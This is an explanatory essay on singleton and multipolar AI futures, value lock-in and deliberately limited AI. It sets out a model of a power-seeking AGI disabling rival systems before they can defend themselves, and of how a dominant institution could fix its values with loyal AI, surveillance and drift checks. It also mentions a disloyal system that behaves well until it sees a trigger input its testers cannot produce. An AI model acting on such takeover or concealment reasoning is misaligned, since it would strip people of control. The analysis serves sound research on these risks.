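# Singleton and multipolar AI scenarios, value lock-in, and whether developer-set goals limit capability

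## What singleton, multipolar, lock-in and hobbled mean

Singleton and multipolar scenarios describe two broad ways power might end up distributed once people have built AI that matches or exceeds human ability. In a singleton, one agency at the top of the world order makes the final decisions and can stop anyone from displacing it. In a multipolar world, several agencies hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. People who study the long-run future care about the difference because advanced AI might let whoever holds power fix a set of values for a very long time, which they call value lock-in.

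Developers may give an AI system an explicit goal, stated as an objective function, a reward or a written specification. This may leave the system "hobbled", meaning less capable than it could have been. A world that runs on hobbled systems may have different possible futures.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people in nearly every field.

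### One agency at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. *What is a Singleton* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

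A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens lived close enough to interfere with it. The universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Another is a human mind that someone has copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. Two other examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced people or cultures come to accept the same basic values, and Bostrom counts the values together with everyone who holds them as an "agency". In the other, a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers spreads across the world. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can monitor and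 enforce compliance, it is in the holdouts' interest to join. If the code prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, the result is a singleton.

A singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could set its goals by electing representatives. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life if it only enforced a few background conditions, such as security. On Bostrom's account, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a race to use up the resources of space. Because the concept is so broad, we can infer very little about life inside a given singleton from the label alone.

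Writers on AI often use "singleton" more narrowly. *Paths to singleton*, an outline of how a rapid rise in AI ability could end, applies the word only to a single superintelligent agent that controls everything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The polarity problem* calls an outcome "unipolar" when one superintelligence shapes the future and "multipolar" when several do, whether they cooperate or fight. A world where thousands of AI systems jointly enforce one binding treaty is multipolar by this definition, which counts superintelligences. It is also a singleton in Bostrom's sense if the treaty coordinates the systems tightly enough, because his sense depends on where final authority lies, not on the number of machines. Bostrom's wider sense is more useful for questions about values, since a shared and enforced code could fix values as firmly as a single machine could.

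A singleton is also different from the decisive strategic advantage that might produce it. Bostrom described this advantage in a later book as a level of advantage that would allow complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) defines it more specifically as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. Someone with this advantage could set up a singleton, but might not. A singleton that grows out of shared values or a spreading moral code doesn't require anyone to have such an advantage.

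### A few rivals or a very large population

"Multipolar" can also describe very different situations, such as two superpowers with one advanced system each, or millions of AI agents that trade, compete and bargain. In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), Inoue uses the word only for an oligopoly, in which a few states or companies hold the technology and compete, and likens this to Aristotle's rule by the few. Inoue calls the case with many systems an "ecosystem", a term from Japanese AI alignment researchers for a network of many AI systems, people and companies that depend on one another. This case corresponds to rule by the many.

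Takahashi uses the same two terms but distinguishes them by what prevents a decisive lead. In Takahashi's multipolar scenario, such a lead is technically possible, but treaties or politics keep anyone from taking it. In the ecosystem scenario, the systems reach a performance limit before any can gain such a lead, and society comes to depend on them so heavily that switching them off is no more practical than switching off the power grid. A multipolar world that rests on treaties could therefore still turn into a singleton if the treaties failed.

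The number of systems also affects the chance that any of them shares human values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask readers to imagine that each new AGI has a ten percent chance of sharing them. A single dominant system would then probably not share human values, while in a very large population about a tenth of the systems would. With only three rival systems, there is still about a 73 percent chance (0.9³) that none does. These figures assume that each system's values are independent of the others', so a million copies of one model would count as a single system.

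### When values are locked in

In *Weak point in most important century lock in*, Holden Karnofsky uses "lock-in" for a future in which who holds power, or which religions and ideologies dominate, stays the same indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years. This plain meaning is good enough for most conversation.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), written for Forethought by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years. It defines lock-in as a fall in uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards. Global value lock-in applies this idea to the values of the powerful. Before the event, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values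 from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it.

Suppose ten value systems each have a 10 percent chance of prevailing, and then some event leaves two of them with a combined 98 percent chance. Values are now largely locked in, even though nobody can say which of the two will prevail.

An ignorant observer is uncertain about everything, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman judge how stable something is from the viewpoint of a hypothetical observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. They also don't require a lock-in to be permanent. One that ended after a billion years because aliens arrived would still count if it had made a large difference to the value of the future.

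Lock-in also does not require a singleton. In one of their examples, independent groups send out waves of space colonists in different directions, which makes global coordination permanently impossible and locks in a multipolar world. They argue that AI is relevant to lock-in because it could preserve a detailed set of values without error and supply institutions with workers that keep to those values.

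The philosopher Toby Ord had used the term somewhat differently. In *The precipice* (2020), he describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which might mean extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. On this account, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Because this definition depends on what someone is able to change, applying it requires saying who has which options. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is often hard, especially for beings whose makers designed them to dislike certain changes.

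The definitions give different results for a world whose sole ruler could reform it at any time but never will. Read literally, Ord's definition does not count this world as locked in, because the ruler could easily change it, while the probabilistic definition does, because change is so unlikely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill regards such cases as central and objects to the word "lock-in" because it suggests that nobody could change the situation.

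MacAskill prefers the phrase "persistent path-dependence", from the essay's title. An effect is path-dependent if it could easily not have happened had history gone differently. It is persistent if it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. To matter for choices made today, it must also predictably change the expected value of the future. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence arrives. The outcome could shape the far future even if the winning government later changed beyond recognition.

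The two camps at Forethought, a research group, differ mostly in vocabulary. MacAskill calls the 2023 definition the best available and says that lock-in, so defined, is a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no clear point where it begins. The disagreement with Ord is more substantive when the ruler is an AI system. Such a system may be able to rewrite its fixed goal but certain never to do so, and a definition based on probability covers this case without having to settle what the system "can" do. The drawback, which the definition's inventors admit, is that it puts a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions in the same class as a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind.

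### Three ways to hobble a system

A hobbled system is one whose goals or restrictions leave it less capable than it could have been with the same chips, data and money. A small, cheap model is therefore not hobbled merely because it is weak. The term also doesn't fit what Takahashi calls the upper-bound scenario, in which human-designed machines reach a fundamental limit below human level, because machines without the restrictions would reach the same limit.

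A system can end up hobbled because its goal is too narrow to require wide ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, learned from expert games and then from millions of games against itself. Winning at Go did not require it to understand language. But people can easily misjudge which goals are this narrow. Language models acquired a great deal of general knowledge by learning to predict the next word of a text, which sounds like a narrower goal than winning a board game. How often narrow goals hobble a system also depends on whether the orthogonality thesis is true. This is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

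A ban on learning anything that might change its goal can hobble a system, however broad that goal is. An AGI has to keep learning facts and adjusting its rules of thumb. If its values are spread through those same rules of thumb, as human values seem to be, new experience might shift them unintentionally, which is called value drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from risky inputs. At the extreme, it could forbid all reasoning that might plausibly lead to drift, and so halt progress in philosophy, or stop technological progress altogether. The loss of ability could be severe, since a civilisation that froze its technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

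A capability ceiling is a limit on ability that a developer, an agreement or a law imposes on purpose, whereas a narrow goal or a learning ban usually limits ability as a side effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to study when self-interested states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence, and finds that they could accept one when the harm from an uncontrolled system exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. The categories can overlap. For example, a treaty that forbade AI systems to redesign themselves would be both a ceiling and a learning ban.

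The word "hobbled" already had some use in AI, in a slightly different sense. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a widely read essay by a former OpenAI employee, used "unhobbling" for "fixing obvious ways in which models are hobbled by default", which means removing limits from existing models. Examples included letting a model work through a problem step by step before answering, giving it tools such as a web browser, letting it take in longer documents, and training it on human ratings of its replies. Such changes raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, from 5 percent for the raw version to 20 percent for the version at release and nearly 40 percent for a later version with better training and tools.

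Nobody chose most of those limits, whereas a ceiling is deliberate. But the fixes often took only a fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, so someone else may also be able to remove a deliberate restriction with little computing power if it leaves the underlying ability in place. A system that never acquired the ability is harder to unhobble.

### Four cases

Whether one agency dominates a world is a separate question from whether that world's AI is hobbled, meaning less capable than it could have been. An agency dominates by being stronger than its rivals, so a singleton can run on hobbled AI as long as nobody else has anything better. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases. A multipolar world in which some rivals accept limits and others refuse them falls between the two lower cells.

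| | AI not hobbled | AI hobbled |
|---|---|---|
| **One agency has the last word** | Full-capability singleton: its AI is as capable as its resources allow | Hobbled singleton: its AI operates under a narrow goal, a learning ban or a ceiling |
| **Several agencies hold comparable power** | Full-capability multipolar world: each rival, in a small group or a large population, has AI as capable as its resources allow | Hobbled multipolar world: all the rivals' AI operates under limits of this kind |

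## What decides whether one AI system or many end up in control

Suppose two developers each build an AGI that seeks power and can plan strategically, and one finishes a few weeks before the other. If the first system can disable the second before it can protect itself, only the first remains. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple mathematical model of this race, the Lag-Attack-Defense model, in which every quantity is a length of time.

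### The race between attack and defence

The model has four durations:

- Takeoff time (TT) starts when an AGI comes into existence and ends when it is acting on its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. Both systems have the same takeoff time.
- Lag time (LT) is how long after the first system the second one begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence.
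- Defence time (DT) is how long a system needs, after takeoff, to plan and set up a defence.

Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the leader can attack after TT + AT, and the follower has its defence ready after LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears in both sums, so it cancels, and the leader wins if

AT < LT + DT.

The leader wins if its lead is longer than the extra time it takes to attack rather than defend. If attacking is quicker than defending, any lead is enough.

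Nobody knows these three durations, but we can get a rough probability by asking which is likely to be longest. The durations can be ordered in six ways. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which someone expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

| Longest to shortest | Outcome | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
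| LT, AT, DT | One system | 0.70 |
| LT, DT, AT | One system | 0.20 |
| DT, AT, LT | One system | 0.01 |
| DT, LT, AT | One system | 0.01 |
| AT, LT, DT | Depends on the exact lengths | 0.04 |
| AT, DT, LT | Depends on the exact lengths | 0.04 |

The four orderings that guarantee a single winner have a combined probability of 0.92. The probability of a single winner is therefore at least 0.92, since the leader might also win in the other two orderings. For example, if an attack takes 10 days, the leader wins with a lag of 6 days and a defence time of 5 days, but not with a lag of 4 days and a defence time of 3 days.

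With a full probability distribution for each duration, we can calculate the probability of a single winner instead of only a bound on it. In another of their examples, the lag (LT) averages 15 days, attack time (AT) 30 days and defence time (DT) 3 days. All three are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days. The leader wins if LT + DT − AT is above zero. Its mean is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days. If the durations are independent, their variances add up to 9 + 1 + 9 = 19, so the standard deviation is about 4.36 days. Zero is then 12/4.36, or about 2.75, standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of a single winner is about 0.003. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the probability is almost 1.

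The figure of 0.003 depends on low uncertainty in attack time. If the standard deviation were 15 days instead of 3, the same calculation would give about 0.22.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think attacks will be quicker than both defences and the lag. Their evidence on the first point comes from computer security. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so attackers have the advantage when both sides have put in little effort. If both sides put in much more, the advantage may shift to defenders, who can eventually find and fix most of the flaws.

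The model also implies that slowing everyone down can help the follower. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the follower is 51 days behind. The leader wins by a day. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50 percent longer, the attack takes 150 days and the follower is ready after 126. The slowdown can help the follower only if attacks take longer than defences.

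### Which assumptions change the answer

The simple model rests on eight assumptions, besides the equal takeoff times:

- **The leader only attacks and the follower only defends.** Letting them choose changes little. A follower's attack on a leader that is defending itself succeeds only if AT + LT < DT, and a follower that prepares an attack has no defence if the leader strikes first.
- **Both act as soon as they can.** A leader that weighs costs and benefits might not attack.
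- **Both know who is ahead.** If they are unsure, both have more reason to defend, which makes a multipolar outcome more likely.
- **There are only two systems.** To end up alone, a leader has to beat every rival, and it has to divide its resources among the attacks. More rivals therefore make a single winner less likely.
- **A finished defence always works and an unfinished one never does.** Without this assumption, relative capability matters, and so does the course of the takeoff.
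- **They interact only once.** Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave repeated conflicts to future work.
- **Neither knows what the other has chosen.** If the follower can detect preparations for an attack, the leader can't count on finding it undefended.
- **They can't bargain.** Deals that both sides keep would favour a multipolar outcome.

The second assumption makes a large difference. Let V be the value to the leader of a successful attack, F the value of a failed one, and N the value of not attacking. The leader gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above (N − F)/(V − F). With V = 100, N = 50 and F = 40, that threshold is about 17 percent. If failure is worth 0, because rivals would retaliate or stop trading with the leader, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack in most cases unless failure is costly. They also think it may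 be easier to influence what AI systems believe and value than to change the three durations directly.

They defend the assumption about bargaining with the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states fight. States may fight because they can gain by misrepresenting private information, or because they can't commit to a deal. A follower has little reason to make concessions if the leader can accept them and attack anyway. But AI systems might find ways to make promises they cannot break. A broad enough bargain of this kind would create a singleton in Bostrom's wide sense.

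The surprising result that takeoff doesn't matter also depends on the assumption that outcomes are certain. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a project with a six-month lead over its rival. The project needs nine months to get from human level to a "crossover point", after which the system drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. It would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover. In the simple model, this matters only if it changes the attack, defence or lag times. But if stronger attackers are more likely to win, a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up favours the leader.

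### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

How much a lead is worth depends on whether a more capable system also improves faster. Suppose a system's capability C grows according to

dC/dt = kC^r,

where k sets the overall speed and r measures the returns to self-improvement. Let A be the leader's capability and B the follower's, with the same k and r for both. The logarithm of the ratio A/B then changes at the rate k(A^(r−1) − B^(r−1)). Since A is larger than B, this rate is negative when r is below 1, zero when r is exactly 1, and positive when r is above 1.

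Here is what happens if the leader starts out twice as capable as the follower (A = 2, B = 1) and k is 1 per year:

| Returns | Ratio of leader to follower |
|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | Falls from 2 to 1.14 after ten years, and approaches 1 |
| r = 1 | Stays at 2 |
| r = 2 | Reaches 6 after about five months and 51 just before six months, then grows without limit |

In the first case the absolute gap still grows, from 1 unit to about 5, even though the relative gap shrinks. In the last case the leader's capability becomes infinite after six months. This is impossible, so the equation must stop applying before then.

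We can use this to test a proposed condition for a singleton, that capability must double in much less time than the leader's head start over its closest competitor. When r = 1, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lead ÷ doubling time). A six-month lead makes it twice as capable as its competitor if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if capability doubles every month. So the condition is about right when r = 1.

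When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The leader's head start might exceed the doubling time at first but later fall short of it, so the leader would have to use its advantage early. When r is above 1, each doubling is quicker, and a lead shorter than the first doubling time could still become enormous. The doubling time at the start of the race is therefore not enough to predict who wins.

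The leader also has to turn its capability into control before rivals catch up. Breaking into rivals' computers and deleting or corrupting their models might be quick enough. Winning elections, or earning enough money to outbid everyone for computer chips, would probably take longer than a lead of a few months. A leader that could beat any single rival might still lose to a coalition of them. If each new generation of AI needs three to six months of training, a six-month lead allows only one or two rounds of improvement. Systems that can learn continuously, or improve the software around a trained model, could improve faster.

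### How long recent leads have been

Which AI company leads has changed recently. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous blogger, compares developers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. OpenAI's rate of improvement on this index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI then led for a while, but Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025 and it overtook OpenAI.

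Nostalgebraist suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, but that Anthropic got it later. If so, adopting an important method about a year earlier did not give OpenAI a lasting advantage. Public scores don't cover unreleased models, where the lead could be larger. Developers can shorten the lag further by publishing their models' weights, the numbers that define a trained network, because others can then start from those models.

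METR's "time horizon" is one useful measure of the speed of AI progress. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR originally found that this length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's updated estimates, puts the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months. At this rate, a three-month lead makes the leader's time horizon 1.8 times as long as its rival's, and a six-month lead makes it 3.3 times as long. These advantages are useful but far smaller than the factor of 64 in the earlier example.

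Progress may have sped up again in 2026. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal data on perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code that they had not been trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

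It isn't clear that AI improving AI caused this jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text. A model released around March 2026 then combined two years of research. On this account, much of the jump is delayed progress, which OpenAI can't repeat every year.

Other measures also show a less dramatic change. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish technology site Techkoll, reports that the ECI does not show the break seen in OpenAI's perplexity data. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity, leaves out the effects of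 reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the earlier acceleration on three of four measures, the exception being a set of programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

If rivals stay within a few months of each other, doubling times of several months make a multipolar world more likely. That could change if AI starts doing most AI research and doubling times fall to weeks.

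### Whether growth can stay fast

A group at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, lists seven things that might slow progress from AGI to superintelligence:

- a shortage of good training data
- costs, energy use and demand for chips that grow too fast
- limits of today's neural networks
- research that gets harder as the easy discoveries run out
- an inability to form concepts beyond those humans already have
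- a lack of good ways to evaluate abilities above human level
- deliberate slowdowns, by regulation or otherwise

They give possible remedies for each, such as AI-generated data for the first, and treat the size of every effect as an open question.

Each of these obstacles would affect a lead differently. Harder research and a lack of evaluation methods would probably slow the leader first, and followers could copy its solutions. Rising costs could help a rich leader, since poorer rivals might have to drop out. A slowdown would preserve, shrink or reverse the lead depending on who complied.

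In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case against expecting explosive growth. Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This would require growth to accelerate over a long period, which Thorstad considers an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. Accelerating growth can slow, as world population growth did after a well-known 1960 model extrapolated it to an infinite population in 2026.

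Thorstad gives four further reasons for doubt. First, good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Second, bottlenecks limit the whole process. If we can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm's work, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Third, physical limits, such as the size of atoms, eventually constrain progress. Fourth, exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather prediction.

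Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is roughly the claim that r stays at 1 or higher. Chalmers supported it by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. But one example from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

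Genewein and colleagues reply to the point that ideas get harder to find. They and Thorstad both cite an estimate that keeping up the same pace of progress in computer chips took about eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company with AI researchers could run more copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). At that rate, a company could run eighteen times as many AI researchers after about fifteen months.

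Thorstad thinks diminishing returns come from the problem rather than the researcher, so AI researchers would face them too. Genewein and colleagues largely accept this but argue that the supply of researchers could grow faster than the difficulty, at least for some years. They admit that AI researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Their estimate also depends on companies buying more chips, which can't continue at this pace forever.

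Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed amount of computing power, which corresponds to r being above 1 in the growth equation. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes this moderately more likely. Extra research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Some algorithmic improvements also work well only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concludes that this weakens the case for such acceleration only slightly, given how companies probably measure progress.

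Thorstad challenged supporters of the hypothesis to name a measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially. Since then, METR's time horizon has become a good candidate. It has recently grown about tenfold a year, roughly as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate effective computing power is growing. That is much faster than linear growth, though it doesn't show that the trend will last for many more orders of magnitude.

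To become a singleton, the leader may only need growth to last until it has enough of an advantage to disable its rivals before they can defend themselves. Growth could level off soon afterwards, as Thorstad expects, and the leader would still be in control. If growth levelled off before then, followers would have time to catch up.

### The case for an eventual singleton

Even if no system wins the initial race, a singleton could form much later. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, and he considers this more likely true than not. Part of his argument is that people have lived in larger and larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also have multinational organisations and regional alliances. If this trend continues, people will eventually form a single unit.

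Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might make a singleton easier to establish, although cryptography could make central control harder. A disaster might increase support for a singleton, as the First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the United Nations.

The trend is weak evidence about the final step to a singleton. It could just as well stop at a few large blocs, and political units sometimes break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires dissolved. We also have only one planet's history to go on. The argument gives no date, so it is compatible with a multipolar period lasting centuries. It also does not favour a single AI system over other kinds of singleton.

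## How a single dominant system could keep its values fixed

A singleton's values might change considerably over a thousand years. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to prevent this. They imagine a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power, can make any number of loyal AI systems, and tries to stay in control for as long as it can. They think it could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build such an institution than about whether it is possible.

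To keep its values fixed, a dominant institution would have to record them in detail, correct errors in the record, and keep copies in many places. It would also have to align the AI systems that do its work, stop their values from drifting, and suppress its rivals.

### Recording values in minds

People can already preserve values in writing, but texts leave a lot out. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that modern technology created. An institution with AGI could store its values in a mind that can consider new questions. This might be a whole-brain emulation, a copy of a particular person's brain that runs on a computer. It might also be a new AI system that has discussed many borderline cases with the institution's founders and has enough data about the founders to predict what they would have thought of new cases.

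The method would work for many kinds of values, such as reverence for a particular religion, a ban on certain weapons, or a rule that major decisions must be made democratically. It might not work for values that include an objection to lock-in.

### Correcting errors and spreading copies

Stored data slowly picks up errors. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of getting a particular bit wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong is

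3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 percent.

With five copies, at least three have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about 0.001 percent.

Extra copies help much less if the errors share a cause. The last column below shows the result if a tenth of the original 1 percent comes from events that damage every copy at once.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority, independent errors | Chance if a tenth of errors hit all copies |
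|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% |

In the last column, no number of copies can bring the chance below 0.1 percent.

These figures are for a single vote, and an institution that wanted to last would have to compare and repair its copies repeatedly. The number of copies needed would still be manageable. If 1 percent of the bits in each copy flipped every year, independently, and a computer repaired all the copies annually, 37 copies would preserve a petabyte of data for a billion years with only about a 0.1 percent chance of a single wrong bit. Modern error-correcting codes need much less storage. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result. The extra hardware grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a trillion-step calculation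 needs only about twice as much redundancy as a million-step one.

Error correction by voting among copies can't preserve data if every copy is stored on a medium that wears out. Finnveden made this point in reply to a reader's question, giving the example of a magnetic hard drive that has lost its magnetism. The institution would therefore have to keep moving its data to new hardware.

A dominant system could guard against local disasters such as earthquakes by keeping copies of its data, AI systems and essential supplies around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy everything. Toby Ord put the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 for this century. If the risk were the same in every century, a civilisation would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years.

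Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect an AI civilisation to survive natural disasters much better than humanity would. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly because dust would block the sunlight that plants need. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared, and biological pandemics wouldn't affect them. The changing Sun will probably kill all complex life on Earth in one or two billion years, so an institution would have to settle other solar systems to last longer than that.

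### Aligning the workers and preventing drift

A perfect record of values is useless if the AI systems that run the institution don't act on it. Emulations of the founders would share the founders' goals, but people care about themselves, so each copy might put its own happiness first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think newly designed AI systems would eventually be easier to control. They accept that nobody has solved the alignment problem but think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of it, because human-level AI would be enough. The institution could also use slow and expensive alignment methods, since it could ban any unaligned AI that would otherwise outcompete its own.

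Aligned systems might still drift as they learn. The institution could take several precautions:

- **Consult the original.** For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them discuss it. The copies would have had almost no chance to drift.
- **Reset and re-test the others.** It could return most of its AI systems to a tested state after each job. Systems that had to learn for longer would have supervisors that had learned less. For example, an AI researcher might need a less experienced copy of itself to approve every new design.
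- **Refuse to consider some inputs.** If an argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could train a weak AI to recognise and block it. It could then settle the original question with an option that was safe but not the best.

The first two precautions require a way to tell drift from ordinary learning. A system that has learned about a century of events ought to change some of its opinions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs of drift. The better-informed system might contradict a clearly stated value. A less-informed copy, given a fair summary of the better-informed system's plans, might be confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken. Or the better-informed system's conclusions might depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. The second sign is hard to use because a summary that leaves out one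 crucial fact can make a good decision sound terrible.

Votes among AI systems remove random drift, but like votes among memory chips, they don't correct errors that the voters share. If one copy of a model finds a bad argument convincing, the others probably will too. Tests can also miss a disloyal system, which could behave well until it saw an input that it could recognise but its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. The proposed remedy is to supervise a system closely whenever it receives such an input.

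### The cost of suppressing rivals

An institution with loyal AI systems wouldn't depend on anyone else's work, so its opponents couldn't bring it down by going on strike and would have to attack it. An extreme way to stop them would be to assign a human-level AI to watch each person all the time.

If AGI could have run on 2022 hardware, using it to watch all eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. This estimate assumes eight Nvidia A100 chips per person, which together probably matched the computing power of a human brain and cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade. A hundredfold fall would cut the total to $7 trillion a year, and AGI would probably also make the world much richer.

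Much less surveillance might be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building powerful weapons or armies, and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control. If it used less capable AI because that AI's goals were more stable, it would also have to stop anyone from building more capable AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure about computer security, since a hack might do far more damage in a highly centralised world.

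### A constitution that enforces itself

MacAskill gives a more concrete version of the plan in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. In his scenario, a country, company or alliance that dominates the world wants to keep a constitution in force forever. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then lets the AGI run the country, or builds all its military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI about unclear cases. It stores the AGI's weights in several places and reloads the original from time to time to check that newer systems are still loyal. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

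MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime could keep its AI workforce loyal by saving a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replacing its AI workers with fresh copies. Several powers could also use these methods to enforce a treaty.

A constitution of this kind could allow some changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection.

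MacAskill imagines Stalin using the same technology in the 1950s to copy his own mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A later regime that could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, could create a population that sincerely supported it, so it might not need to watch its citizens.

The technology doesn't have to be ready at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a world government that can probably stay in power for 10 years uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. Twenty-seven such periods add up to more than a billion years. If the leaders had a 95 percent chance of surviving each period, their chance of surviving all 27 would be only 25 percent. If their chance of failure started at 5 percent and halved each period, it would be about 90 percent. Escape velocity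 therefore requires the risk per period to fall quickly as the periods get longer.

Karnofsky adds that a society that opposes lock-in has to keep avoiding it, whereas a society that favours lock-in could bring it about in a few years. If the chance of lock-in were 1 percent in each century, the cumulative chance would be about 63 percent after a hundred centuries and almost 100 percent after a thousand. But a society might lower the chance over time, for example by making it harder for anyone to seize power.

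### Why governments have changed in the past

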